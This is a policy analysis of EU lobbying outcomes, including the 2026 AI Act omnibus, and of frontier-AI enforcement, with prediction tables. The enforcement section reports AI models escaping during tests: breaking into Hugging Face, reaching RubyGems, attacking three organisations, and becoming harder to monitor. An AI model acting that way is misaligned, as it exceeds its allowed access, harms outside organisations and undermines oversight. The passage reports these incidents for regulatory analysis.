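| Marking AI-generated content | Delayed: six extra months for existing systems | Delayed: four extra months |
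| Staff knowledge of AI | Cut: governments and the Commission promote it instead | Weakened: companies must support it but needn't guarantee any level |
| Registering systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk | Cut | Kept, with less information |
| Using sensitive data to correct bias | Allowed for more companies | Allowed for more companies, where strictly necessary |
| AI in machinery | No exemption | Cut: exempt from most of the Act, with equivalent rules to follow under machinery law |
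| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Nothing | Added: a ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Left alone | Left alone |

Some of these results match lobbyists' requests. CCIA Europe asked for fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the final law uses both. But they were already the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal, and members of Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. CCIA Europe also wanted an extra year for marking AI-generated content and got a third of that. Telecoms associations failed to get the high-risk rules postponed until a year after the standards were in place.

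Several business organisations wrote to Parliament and the Council in March to ask that AI in sectors with their own product safety laws be regulated under those laws. Only machinery got this exemption. For other products, such as toys and medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where the AI Act duplicates existing requirements and can give way to them. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the policy scholar Philip Haynes, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI. Germany's large machinery industry helps explain its government's interest, but doesn't show that German pressure produced the exemption.

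Opponents saved some of what the Commission had wanted to cut. Citizen groups, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the EU's data protection authorities all objected to ending registration, and the final law kept it. The authorities also opposed the change to staff training and wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive data. As with the proposed GDPR changes, the authorities' support probably helped the campaigners.

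The new ban came from public anger over a scandal, although the law was meant to reduce duties. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had asked to undress people in photographs. A company may no longer sell a system intended for this, or one that can easily do it and lacks adequate safeguards.

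Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. In March it had adopted its own position by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that in June the European People's Party, Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens mostly voted in favour and the Left mostly against. The three groups to the right of the European People's Party accounted for 135 of the abstentions. The omnibus therefore didn't depend on the right-wing majority that has worried environmental groups since the 2024 elections.

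The Council gave its approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Why the rules for general-purpose models survived

The omnibus left developers' duties unchanged and made one small change to the rules on codes of practice. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and can no longer approve one through an implementing act. Developers can still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate.

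The companies that signed the July 2025 letter had asked for a pause here too, but they didn't get one. The most likely reason is that the argument about late standards didn't apply to general-purpose models. By the time the Commission made its proposal, the code was finished, most large developers had signed it and the duties had applied for over three months. Postponing them would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following.

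The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Scoring a proposal that cuts rules

Dür and colleagues' formula needs care when a proposal cuts rules, because the reversion point moves to the other end of the scale. Suppose 0 means no duties and 100 means the existing duties, which are the reversion point. In this example, business wants 0, defenders of the law want 100 and the outcome is 60. These numbers are illustrative and don't measure the AI omnibus.

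- Business: |0 − 100| − |0 − 60| = +40
- Defenders of the law: |100 − 100| − |100 − 60| = −40

The defenders can't score above 0 however well they lobby, and neither could many business groups in the 2015 study. If the starting point had been 0 and the defenders had been asking for new rules, the same outcome would have been a gain of 60.

Exaggerating demands also affects the two sides' scores differently. In this example, a citizen group that would be content with 80 scores 0 (20 − 20), but it scores −40 if it publicly demands 100. A business group that would accept 40 scores +40 whether it asks for 40 or 0.

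Klüver's method would start from the Commission's draft instead. If that draft stood at 50, an outcome of 60 would be a success for the defenders, because the negotiators moved the text towards them. This is roughly what happened with registration. Companies gained a little compared with the 2024 Act because they have to register less information, but citizen groups gained much more compared with the Commission's proposal because the negotiators kept the duty to register.

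A single score for the whole omnibus would hide most of these differences. Business gained on the timetable, but nobody gained or lost on the duties for general-purpose models. The ban on sexual deepfakes was a new rule, so its reversion point was 0.

### How the August deadline affected the talks

Under the original Act, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started to apply on 2 August 2026. Negotiators aimed to adopt the omnibus before then, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before that date and three days after publication instead of the usual twenty.

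Delay had helped companies in the ePrivacy dispute, but here a long negotiation would have hurt them because the existing law was about to become stricter. Members of Parliament knew that companies and the Commission needed a deal by the summer, so those who wanted to keep registration or add the deepfake ban could hold out for those terms.

Their threat had limits. If the talks had failed, companies would have faced duties without standards, and some countries would have had no authority ready to enforce them. Few governments wanted to explain that to their industries. Defenders of the Act would have kept the full rules in law, but the rules might have had little effect at first. Both sides therefore had a reason to settle, which probably explains why negotiators argued more about what to add to the delay than about whether to have one.

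The deadline also encouraged them to put off difficult questions. They left most of the overlap between the AI Act and product safety laws for the Commission to sort out later.

The Commission's omnibus proposal on data, published the same day, offers a rough comparison. It had no such deadline and was still in Parliament in December 2026. It was also more controversial, so the deadline can't explain the whole difference in speed.

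### Too much change or too little

BEUC argued that the digital omnibus proposals went far beyond targeted changes. It objected to the delay, the weaker duty on staff knowledge and the wider use of sensitive data, among other things. Parliament and the Council met some of these objections, but not the one about the delay.

The 16-month delay will have effects long after the high-risk rules begin, because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market by then. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting those rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. AI products change often, so many companies will probably lose the exemption before long, but some systems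 launched during the delay will stay outside the rules for years.

By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the EU has only bought time. Industry had similar complaints about the wider omnibus programme. Stan reports that a representative of BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation, described the effort to reduce burdens as "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks.

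Parliament's two rapporteurs described the law almost as differently as its critics did. In the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, the conservative Arba Kokalari said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". The liberal Michael McNamara said the omnibus extended some timelines while preserving the Act's architecture. Both descriptions are fair, because companies got a long postponement but the requirements they will eventually face are nearly unchanged, except for machinery.

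### Whether the Act delays new models

Companies often say that EU rules force them to release AI products late in Europe. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives several examples. Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, and its chatbots reached the EU 18 months after the United States. Many European policymakers suspect that companies hold products back to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The companies say they are being careful.

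The best test so far is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU.

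The researchers then searched public sources for the main cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases they had found in the two markets. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

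The companies are largely right that regulation delays some models, but until May 2026 they had little reason to blame the AI Act. The comparison with the UK partly supports this, because companies delayed models there too. The UK has no AI Act, but its data protection law is similar to the GDPR. GovAI attributes the higher EU figure to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how data protection law applies to language models.

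The study doesn't rule out the AI Act causing delays in the future. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten of the 96 months covered, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later. Public sources also include companies' accounts of their own decisions, and a company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame existing ones for a delay.

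Despite those doubts, the recent trend doesn't fit the claim that the Act keeps new models out. GovAI found no case in which a company delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans, because US export controls had led Anthropic to pull two of its models.

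The study counts model releases, but much of the criticism of the Act concerns products built on models. Apple blamed the DMA when it held back Apple Intelligence features in the EU, but Apple is not among the four companies in the study. Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur who decided not to offer a personalised teaching tool in Europe because the Act would treat it as high-risk. One story is weak evidence, but a count of model releases would miss such cases even if they were common.

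## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares 14 laws and proposals. "Largest concession" means the stage at which the supporters of a change gave up the most. The entries for unity and salience are rough judgements.

| Law or proposal | Who wanted change | Business united? | Salience | Parliament's role | Who supplied key facts | Largest concession | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
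| REACH, 2001–06 | Environment officials, some governments, environmental groups | Mostly | High | Co-legislator; cut testing, stricter on substitution | Companies and consultants | Before the 2003 proposal | Weakened |
| Software patents, 2002–05 | Commission, large patent holders | No | Medium | Co-legislator; rejected it | Both sides | Final vote | Stopped |
| ACTA, to 2012 | Commission, governments, rights holders | Mostly | Low, then very high | Consent only; rejected it | Negotiators, then leaks | Final vote | Stopped |
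| Copyright Directive, 2016–19 | Commission, rights holders | No | High | Co-legislator; amended it | Both sides | Parliament's 2018 text | Weakened |
| GDPR, 2012–16 | Commission, privacy groups | Partly | High from June 2013 | Co-legislator; stricter | Commission and companies | Council's position | Weaker on profiling, stricter on fines |
| ePrivacy Regulation, 2017–25 | Commission, privacy groups | Mostly | Medium | Co-legislator; stricter | Publishers, advertisers, telecoms firms | Council deadlock | Delayed, then stopped |
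| DSA, 2020–22 | Commission, France, citizen groups | Mostly, on advertising | Medium | Co-legislator; stricter | Platforms, a whistleblower | Parliament, before the trilogue | Passed, with narrow advertising bans added |
| DMA, 2020–22 | Commission, France, rival firms | No | Medium | Co-legislator; stricter | Platforms and their rivals | Trilogue | Passed, with a messaging duty added |
| REACH revision, 2020–26 | Commission at first, environmental groups | Mostly | Low | None | Commission and industry | Before any proposal | Delayed, then stopped |
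| PFAS restriction, 2020– | Five governments | Mostly | Medium | Veto only | Governments, ECHA, companies | Expert assessment | Delayed, undecided |
| Chemicals omnibus, 2025–26 | Commission, industry | Apparently | Low | Co-legislator; resisted one cut | Unclear | Parliament and trilogue | Passed; duties cut |
| AI Act, general-purpose models, 2021–24 | Parliament, citizen groups | Partly | High from late 2022 | Co-legislator; stricter | Developers, some researchers | Trilogue | Duties added, lighter than Parliament wanted |
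| AI omnibus, 2025–26 | Commission, business | Mostly | Medium | Co-legislator; shared in adding a ban | Companies, data protection authorities | Parliament and Council | Passed; high-risk rules delayed |
| Data omnibus, 2025– | Commission, business | Mostly | Medium | Co-legislator; no position yet | Companies, data protection authorities | Council's position | Undecided |

### Does business lose when issues are salient?

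ACTA fits this claim best, since large firms lost once protests made the obscure treaty famous. Public attention also helped raise the GDPR's fines and ban sexual deepfakes in the AI omnibus. The REACH revision is the opposite case but also fits, because few people followed it and it disappeared without a vote.

The original REACH fits the pattern worst, because it was one of the most publicised EU laws of its time and industry still won large cuts. The focus of public attention probably mattered more than the amount. Industry had centred the REACH debate on jobs, whereas the ACTA debate came to centre on secrecy and the internet.

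The statistical studies disagree about the effect of press coverage. Dür and colleagues found no effect, though their sample contained few proposals that the press ignored. Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, found a very large effect. They asked 183 lobbyists whether their own group had been influential and which other groups had been, and counted a group as influential only if it and at least one other group said so. On issues with little press coverage, a group with one employee had a 3% chance of being influential and a group with 50 employees had a 70% chance. On issues with heavy coverage, the figures were 25% and 7%.

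These figures are about a group's size, not whether it represents business, and they are based on reputation. They also come from the same 41 issues and 183 survey answers as the finding that money helps only with public support, so neither result is independent confirmation of the other.

### Does unity help business?

Industry lobbying was generally more successful when companies were united. Lobbying against the Digital Markets Act was less successful because companies were divided, with Spotify and others wanting strict rules. Industry was fairly united against the ePrivacy proposal, which was eventually withdrawn. ACTA fits this pattern least well, because business mostly supported the treaty but only 39 members of the European Parliament voted for it.

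Rasmussen's study of four laws in Parliament supports the claim. Dionigi's later work reaches the same conclusion, but it is not independent evidence, because Dionigi is Rasmussen under a new surname, writing about the same four laws. LSE's *battle for influence* (2014), a summary of her work, finds that companies often agree about product standards, which govern what firms may sell. They tend to split over process standards, which govern how firms work, because national rules differ and a common EU rule therefore costs some firms much more than others. Banks split over the GDPR in roughly this way.

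If anything, the larger sample suggests the opposite. Dür and colleagues found that business scored 29 points below citizen groups where business was united and 21 points below where it was divided. The difference between those gaps could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that unity helps business win. One possible reason is that companies unite most readily against proposals that threaten all of them, so unity may partly reflect how ambitious a proposal is.

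Manufacturers and retailers that buy AI models stood to gain from the AI Act's duties on developers. Yet *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 160 executives, including some from Siemens, Carrefour, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning about the Act's costs. The duties passed anyway. Junk found that diverse coalitions do better on issues that get a lot of public attention and uniform ones on issues that get little, which would explain the outcomes of both ACTA and the REACH revision.

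### Does Parliament favour citizen groups?

Parliament was stricter than the Council in most of the cases, including the GDPR, ePrivacy, the platform laws and general-purpose AI. It also rejected ACTA. The cases and the statistics agree most closely on this point.

REACH again fits the pattern poorly, because Parliament itself cut the registration duties in 2005. Process Engineering's *Parliament modifies White Paper on chemicals policy* (2002) called an earlier vote "a major victory for the chemical industry". That overstates the change, since one of the modifications the magazine listed, an exemption for substances below one tonne a year, matched the White Paper's own threshold.

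Parliament was much less friendly to industry on substitution. Many members wanted to make it mandatory, but Germany, the Netherlands and Poland refused after the chemicals company BASF led a lobbying effort in Germany, according to Chemistry World's *After three long years, negotiations about Reach are finally over*. Parliament therefore can't be described as simply for or against industry on REACH.

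The claim may also be going out of date. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from parliaments elected before 2024, and the current Parliament can pass laws with a right-wing majority.

### Does expertise buy concessions?

Companies' expertise seems to help them most when officials are settling details. The five governments behind the PFAS restriction considered more options for continued use after companies sent thousands of comments, and the drafters of the AI code of practice met separately with developers. Even at this stage the results were mixed, because the code's rules on outside evaluation became stricter.

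REACH most directly contradicts the claim that expertise was decisive. Industry won its 2005 cuts after the KPMG study had undermined the worst cost forecasts. If expertise had been decisive, the study should have weakened industry's position.

The measured effect is also small. Dür and colleagues had officials rate technical knowledge on a five-point scale. Each step up went with two to three more points of success on a scale from −100 to +100, so the difference between "very low" and "very high" was about 8 to 12 points. In their main model, even that difference could have been due to chance. Klüver did find that coalitions supplying more information were more successful, but she measured information by counting words.

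Another explanation comes from Logeart (2025), who found that access to EU policymakers increases lobbying success, mainly through political connections and less through the information lobbyists provide. That fits the letter from Blair, Chirac and Schröder on REACH. It fits the AI Act less well, since Mistral and Aleph Alpha had excellent connections and their governments still lost on binding duties.

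Timing may explain the difference. The REACH letter arrived while the Commission could still rewrite the text freely, because it had not yet made its formal proposal. The three-government paper on AI arrived weeks before the last trilogue, after both Parliament and the Council had accepted some rules for general-purpose AI.

### Do closed stages favour business?

Whether closed stages of lawmaking favour business depends on the stage. Business did well while the Commission was drafting REACH, when it postponed the REACH revision, and in the Council on the GDPR and ePrivacy. It did less well in the trilogues on the DMA and the AI Act. The DMA fits the claim that closed stages favour business worst, because its messaging duty, which only Parliament had proposed, survived the trilogue. In the AI Act trilogue, negotiators extended the strictest duties to more models.

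According to the European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH)* (2006), the last talks on REACH produced stricter rules on substitution than the Commission had proposed, but Parliament failed to get guarantees that members of the chemicals agency would be independent of industry.

*Organized interests and trilogues in a post-regulatory era of EU policy-making* (Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning, 2021), the best study of whether trilogues help business, found that having an office in Brussels mattered more than representing business or a cause. It drew on 100 interviews with people inside and outside the talks, and found that four-column negotiating documents circulated freely among people with contacts in Brussels. Campaigners, by contrast, believe that trilogues do help business. ClientEarth argues that their opacity shuts out most civil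 society organisations while a limited number of stakeholders get privileged access.

Interviewees described more than half of the influence by non-governmental organisations in Parliament as strong, compared with 13.6% of the influence by business. Some members used these organisations to put pressure on the Council, which a representative of one organisation said "happens all the time".

These results are about perceived influence and come from only 42 outside organisations. Greenwood and Roederer-Rynning picked some of these because the organisations had answered an inquiry into trilogue transparency, and they left out individual companies. The study is good evidence that trade associations have no special advantage in trilogues, but it doesn't show whether companies such as Google or BASF have one.

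Business gets more access to the Council's preparatory work. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Business lobbies offered privileged access to secretive Council group* counted the outside speakers at one working party under four presidencies and found that between 64% and 75% of them gave a business perspective, but nobody has shown what those speakers changed.

### Stopping, weakening and delaying

People call three quite different results a lobbying success: stopping a law, weakening it, and delaying it or its enforcement. Nine of the 14 measures would have put new duties on companies. (Software patents and ACTA would have strengthened the rights of large firms, and the three omnibuses cut duties.)

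- **Stopping** happened to two of the nine, the ePrivacy Regulation and the REACH revision. Both ended after years of delay, without a final vote. The two measures that Parliament voted down were ones that large firms had supported.
- **Weakening** is clearest in REACH, the Copyright Directive and the GDPR, if the baseline is the Commission's first published plan. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models became stricter by that measure, and weaker only compared with Parliament's position.
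- **Delay** affected at least eight of the nine. ePrivacy, the REACH revision and the PFAS restriction were slow to reach a decision. REACH, the GDPR, the DSA and the DMA passed, but enforcement has been slow. The AI Act's high-risk rules will start late, though its duties for general-purpose models began on time.

Delay is the most common result in these cases, and it can be worth more to a company than a weaker rule. Suppose a rule would cost a company €100 million a year. A four-year delay would save it €400 million. A weaker rule that cut that cost by a quarter would save €25 million a year, so it would take 16 years to save as much.

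Delay is also the hardest result to attribute to lobbyists. Google wrote that it had worked to slow ePrivacy down, and dozens of companies asked the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. But much of the delay in enforcement came from court cases and understaffed authorities, and the PFAS restriction is slow partly because it covers thousands of substances.

The statistical studies reveal little about delay, because they score only the final text. They do suggest that partial blocking is common, meaning that a law passes but one of its most disputed provisions changes almost nothing. Few Commission proposals fail outright, but Dür and colleagues found that the outcome was within 10 points of the reversion point on 27% of the disputed issues.

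### Why business looks stronger in the cases

Business looks more successful in these cases than in the 2015 study. This is partly because accounts of particular laws usually measure success against an ambitious early plan, while the study measures it against the existing rules. The cases also include decisions that the study left out.

*From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, by Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen, uses case studies of chemicals, financial regulation and trade negotiations to test whether such omissions had hidden business victories. It accepts that business does better on non-legislative decisions, which fits the early history of ACTA, but rejects the objection that business keeps unwelcome proposals off the agenda.

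The dropped REACH revision is now a strong counterexample to that second conclusion, and it comes from one of the fields the study covered. It doesn't disprove the conclusion for the period studied, because the Commission of the 2000s wanted more chemicals regulation, while the Commission that dropped the revision had made competitiveness its priority.

### What 14 cases cannot show

These cases are well documented because people fought over them in public. A trade association that persuades an official to leave out a paragraph before anyone else has seen it leaves almost no trace. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) reports that Transparency International EU's lobbying database added the meetings of Commission managers only in April 2025. For most of the cases here, there is no comparable record of whom those managers met. The cases therefore leave out lobbying that succeeded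 or failed out of public view, including requests that officials ignored.

There are also too few cases to separate the causes. The table has 14 rows, but its six explanatory columns could combine in 64 ways even if each had only two possible values. Several causes tend to change together. When the Commission proposed the DSA and DMA, public distrust of platforms was high, most of the main targets were American, and European companies wanted protection from those platforms. Any of these could have helped the laws pass. The energy crisis, the 2024 elections and industry lobbying overlap similarly in the case of the REACH revision.

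The cases are also not independent of each other, because many of them involve the same companies and campaigners, who learn from one case to the next. Marshall and colleagues found no support in their cases for the idea that business accepts a loss on one proposal in return for a gain on a related one. However, the AI and data omnibuses came out on the same day, and many of the same companies lobbied on both.

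Comparing similar cases helps a little. ACTA and the Copyright Directive drew similar protests, but ACTA failed and the directive passed. However, Parliament could amend the directive but not ACTA, and business was more divided over the directive, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

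## What the evidence predicts for frontier AI rules and their enforcement

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned dozens of developers but fined none of them. The earlier cases suggest that developers of frontier AI, the most capable of these models at a given time, will find it hard to get the duties repealed but much easier to influence how and when the Commission applies them.

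### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The GDPR and the DMA allow fines of a higher percentage. A regulation in force since 10 August covers how developers must give access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings, as Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

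The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers if the dialogues are not enough. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Office asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also pressed developers that had not published a summary of their training data (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

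Most attention has gone to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that escaped during tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing, and Google disclosed a similar incident in September. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the office asked both companies for more information, including about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could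 open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

It is unclear whether the Commission can punish these incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition doesn't fit an accidental escape well. The Commission told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If so, an escape could be evidence that the developer had assessed its risks badly. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, said there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

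Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the compliance and safety units combined, and reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027. In 2025 the Office had neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser.

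### Predictions up to the end of 2028

The percentages below are rough judgements based on the earlier cases and on enforcement so far. Fourteen cases are too few for a calculation.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The EU keeps binding duties on frontier developers until the end of 2028 | 95% | A law that ends them before then |
| The Commission fines no developer for poor risk management before 2028 | 85% | Such a fine in 2026 or 2027 |
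| If no serious incident happens in the EU first, the next revision of the code of practice gives developers wider exceptions from outside testing | 55% | A revision that keeps or narrows the exceptions |
| The AI Office does not test most new frontier models itself, or through experts it chose, in 2027 | 85% | Commission reports showing that it did |
| If a frontier model causes deaths or major damage in the EU, the Commission opens a formal case within six months | 80% | Six months without a case |
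| If Washington threatens tariffs over an AI Act case, the Commission still pursues it | 85% | It closes the case within a year of the threat, without a finding or binding commitments |

Only the Commission can propose repealing the duties on frontier AI developers, and it would be giving up its own powers. If Parliament and the Council could not agree on repeal, the duties would stay in force. The Commission left them alone in the 2026 omnibus, even though it was already committed to deregulation. Some conservatives now want more enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, who opposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk in 2023, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission could cut the duties less visibly by using a delegated act to raise the computing threshold for systemic risk, and fewer developers would then have to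 test for serious risks.

The main platform cases took between 13 and 31 months from opening to decision. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic opened in January 2027 and took as long, it would end between February 2028 and August 2029. It could go faster because both companies have already publicly described what happened, or slower because they can dispute whether the Act covers testing. This prediction excludes fines for withholding information, which would be easier to justify.

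The rules for high-risk systems could also be delayed again. If the harmonised standards are still incomplete in mid-2027, the chance of another postponement, at least for some systems, is about 55%. This prediction would be wrong if the rules started in full on 2 December 2027 without those standards. National governments have been slow too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). However, companies asked for fixed dates so that they could plan, and a second delay would undermine that argument.

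**Guidance and standards.** Whoever revises the code will have to decide how similar a new model must be to an older, safe one to skip outside testing. Developers know most about how their models differ, and in the earlier cases companies' expertise helped them most with details of this kind. But the requirements for outside testing became stricter while the first code was being drafted, so the chance that developers will shape this rule in their favour is only slightly better than even. Technical standards may matter more in the long run, because developers will be able to follow them instead of the code, and companies are well represented on the committee that writes them.

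**Developers' own tests**

Before August, the Office could examine a model only if the company offered access. TechStory reported that OpenAI was offering access but Anthropic had not yet done so. The Office can now demand access, but testing takes specialists, computing power and time, and developers release new models every few months. Three AI policy groups complain in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties rely on developers' "self-declarations".

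The Office also depends on companies to learn about incidents. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service (Soares).

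Scandals changed earlier laws when they broke while EU institutions had a decision to make. The Snowden disclosures came while Parliament was working on the GDPR, and the Grok scandal came during work on the AI omnibus. The ePrivacy Regulation stayed stuck in the Council despite the Cambridge Analytica scandal. After a serious AI incident, the Commission could open a case under the existing AI Act without waiting for a vote.

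The escapes of summer 2026 were a mild test of this. On 11 September a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models, which *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes as new. Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents followed in October. But a spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, and the new proposals on AI liability came from members of Parliament. Even after a serious incident, there is perhaps a one in three chance that the EU would adopt new duties for frontier developers within two years, because the Commission may prefer to show that the existing ones work.

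**American pressure.** US threats probably delayed some platform decisions, but no public evidence shows that they ended a case. AI enforcement is more exposed to this pressure, because most frontier developers are American and almost any strict decision can look discriminatory in Washington. European companies and security agencies also want access to the best models, so recalling one would also hurt the EU. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk cites. This may weaken President Trump's position, but he can impose some tariffs without Congress. US pressure is more likely to delay an AI case than to end it, but a prediction of delay is harder to test because the Commission seldom publishes a timetable for its decisions.

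### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI changes much faster than chemicals or app stores, which mostly helps developers. A 16-month postponement can cover several generations of models, and a decision about one model may come after the company has replaced it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can say they have shut down a model and are using a different one. He suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer had fixed the problem. Fast change also gives officials a good reason to put details in codes and guidance, which are easier to update than laws but easier for companies to influence. But fast change keeps producing incidents, which make it harder for officials to relax the rules unnoticed.

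The small number of developers makes enforcement easier. The European Chemicals Agency has to choose which of tens of thousands of registrations to check, whereas the AI Office's first requests went to a few dozen companies, only some of which build frontier models. Even a small team could follow those closely. A small group of companies can also coordinate its lobbying more easily, although Google and Microsoft disagreed in 2023 about whether extra duties should apply to the most capable models.

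AI companies probably hold even more of the relevant knowledge than chemical producers did. An independent laboratory can test a chemical it buys or an AI model that has been released, but not a model that the developer uses only internally, and the summer's escapes happened in internal tests. The power to demand access would correct much of this imbalance, but it is uncertain how far that power applies before a model is released.

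Security concerns can both strengthen and weaken the enforcement of AI rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has warned that advanced AI can produce tools for breaking into computer systems in minutes or hours, at a fraction of what human experts cost (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen*). Governments therefore have their own reasons to want dangerous models under control. But they also want European developers to succeed, and in 2023 France and Germany put this ahead of binding rules. Security is also a reason to keep the AI Office's dealings with developers confidential, which will make it harder for outsiders to notice a weak settlement.

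Some developers have gone further than most regulated companies in asking for restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development to let safety research catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. This makes repeal less likely, since these companies would have trouble explaining why they wanted fewer safety duties. But their support for a slowdown is a poor predictor of which specific rules they will accept. Online platforms welcomed common rules in the DSA and then lobbied against the most expensive provisions. An AI company could similarly want its rivals to slow down but oppose having outside testers in its own offices.

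### Public opinion and citizen groups

In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans said that AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Most also had a positive view of robots and AI at work. These questions were about workplace AI and were asked in spring 2024, so the answers are an old and indirect guide to what Europeans think about frontier AI after the escapes of 2026.

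Broad public support for controls should still make it risky for companies to campaign openly against the Act, since money seems to help lobbyists mainly when most of the public agrees with them. But few people have an opinion on when a new model is similar enough to an old one to skip outside testing, so regulators can expect little help from public opinion on that question.

Citizen groups have some formal access. The Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission on the AI Act, has 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*. In November the forum elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, and one from a Portuguese AI company.

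Groups that specialise in frontier AI are mostly think tanks without a mass membership. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the November open letter, and two members of Parliament and several researchers joined them. These groups can write a technical comment on a draft code, which many older campaign groups would struggle to do, but can't bring tens of thousands of people onto the streets, as opponents of ACTA and the Copyright Directive did. Consumer and digital-rights organisations have more experience of public campaigns but must divide their staff among many other laws, including the data omnibus.

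### What the proposed remedies would fix

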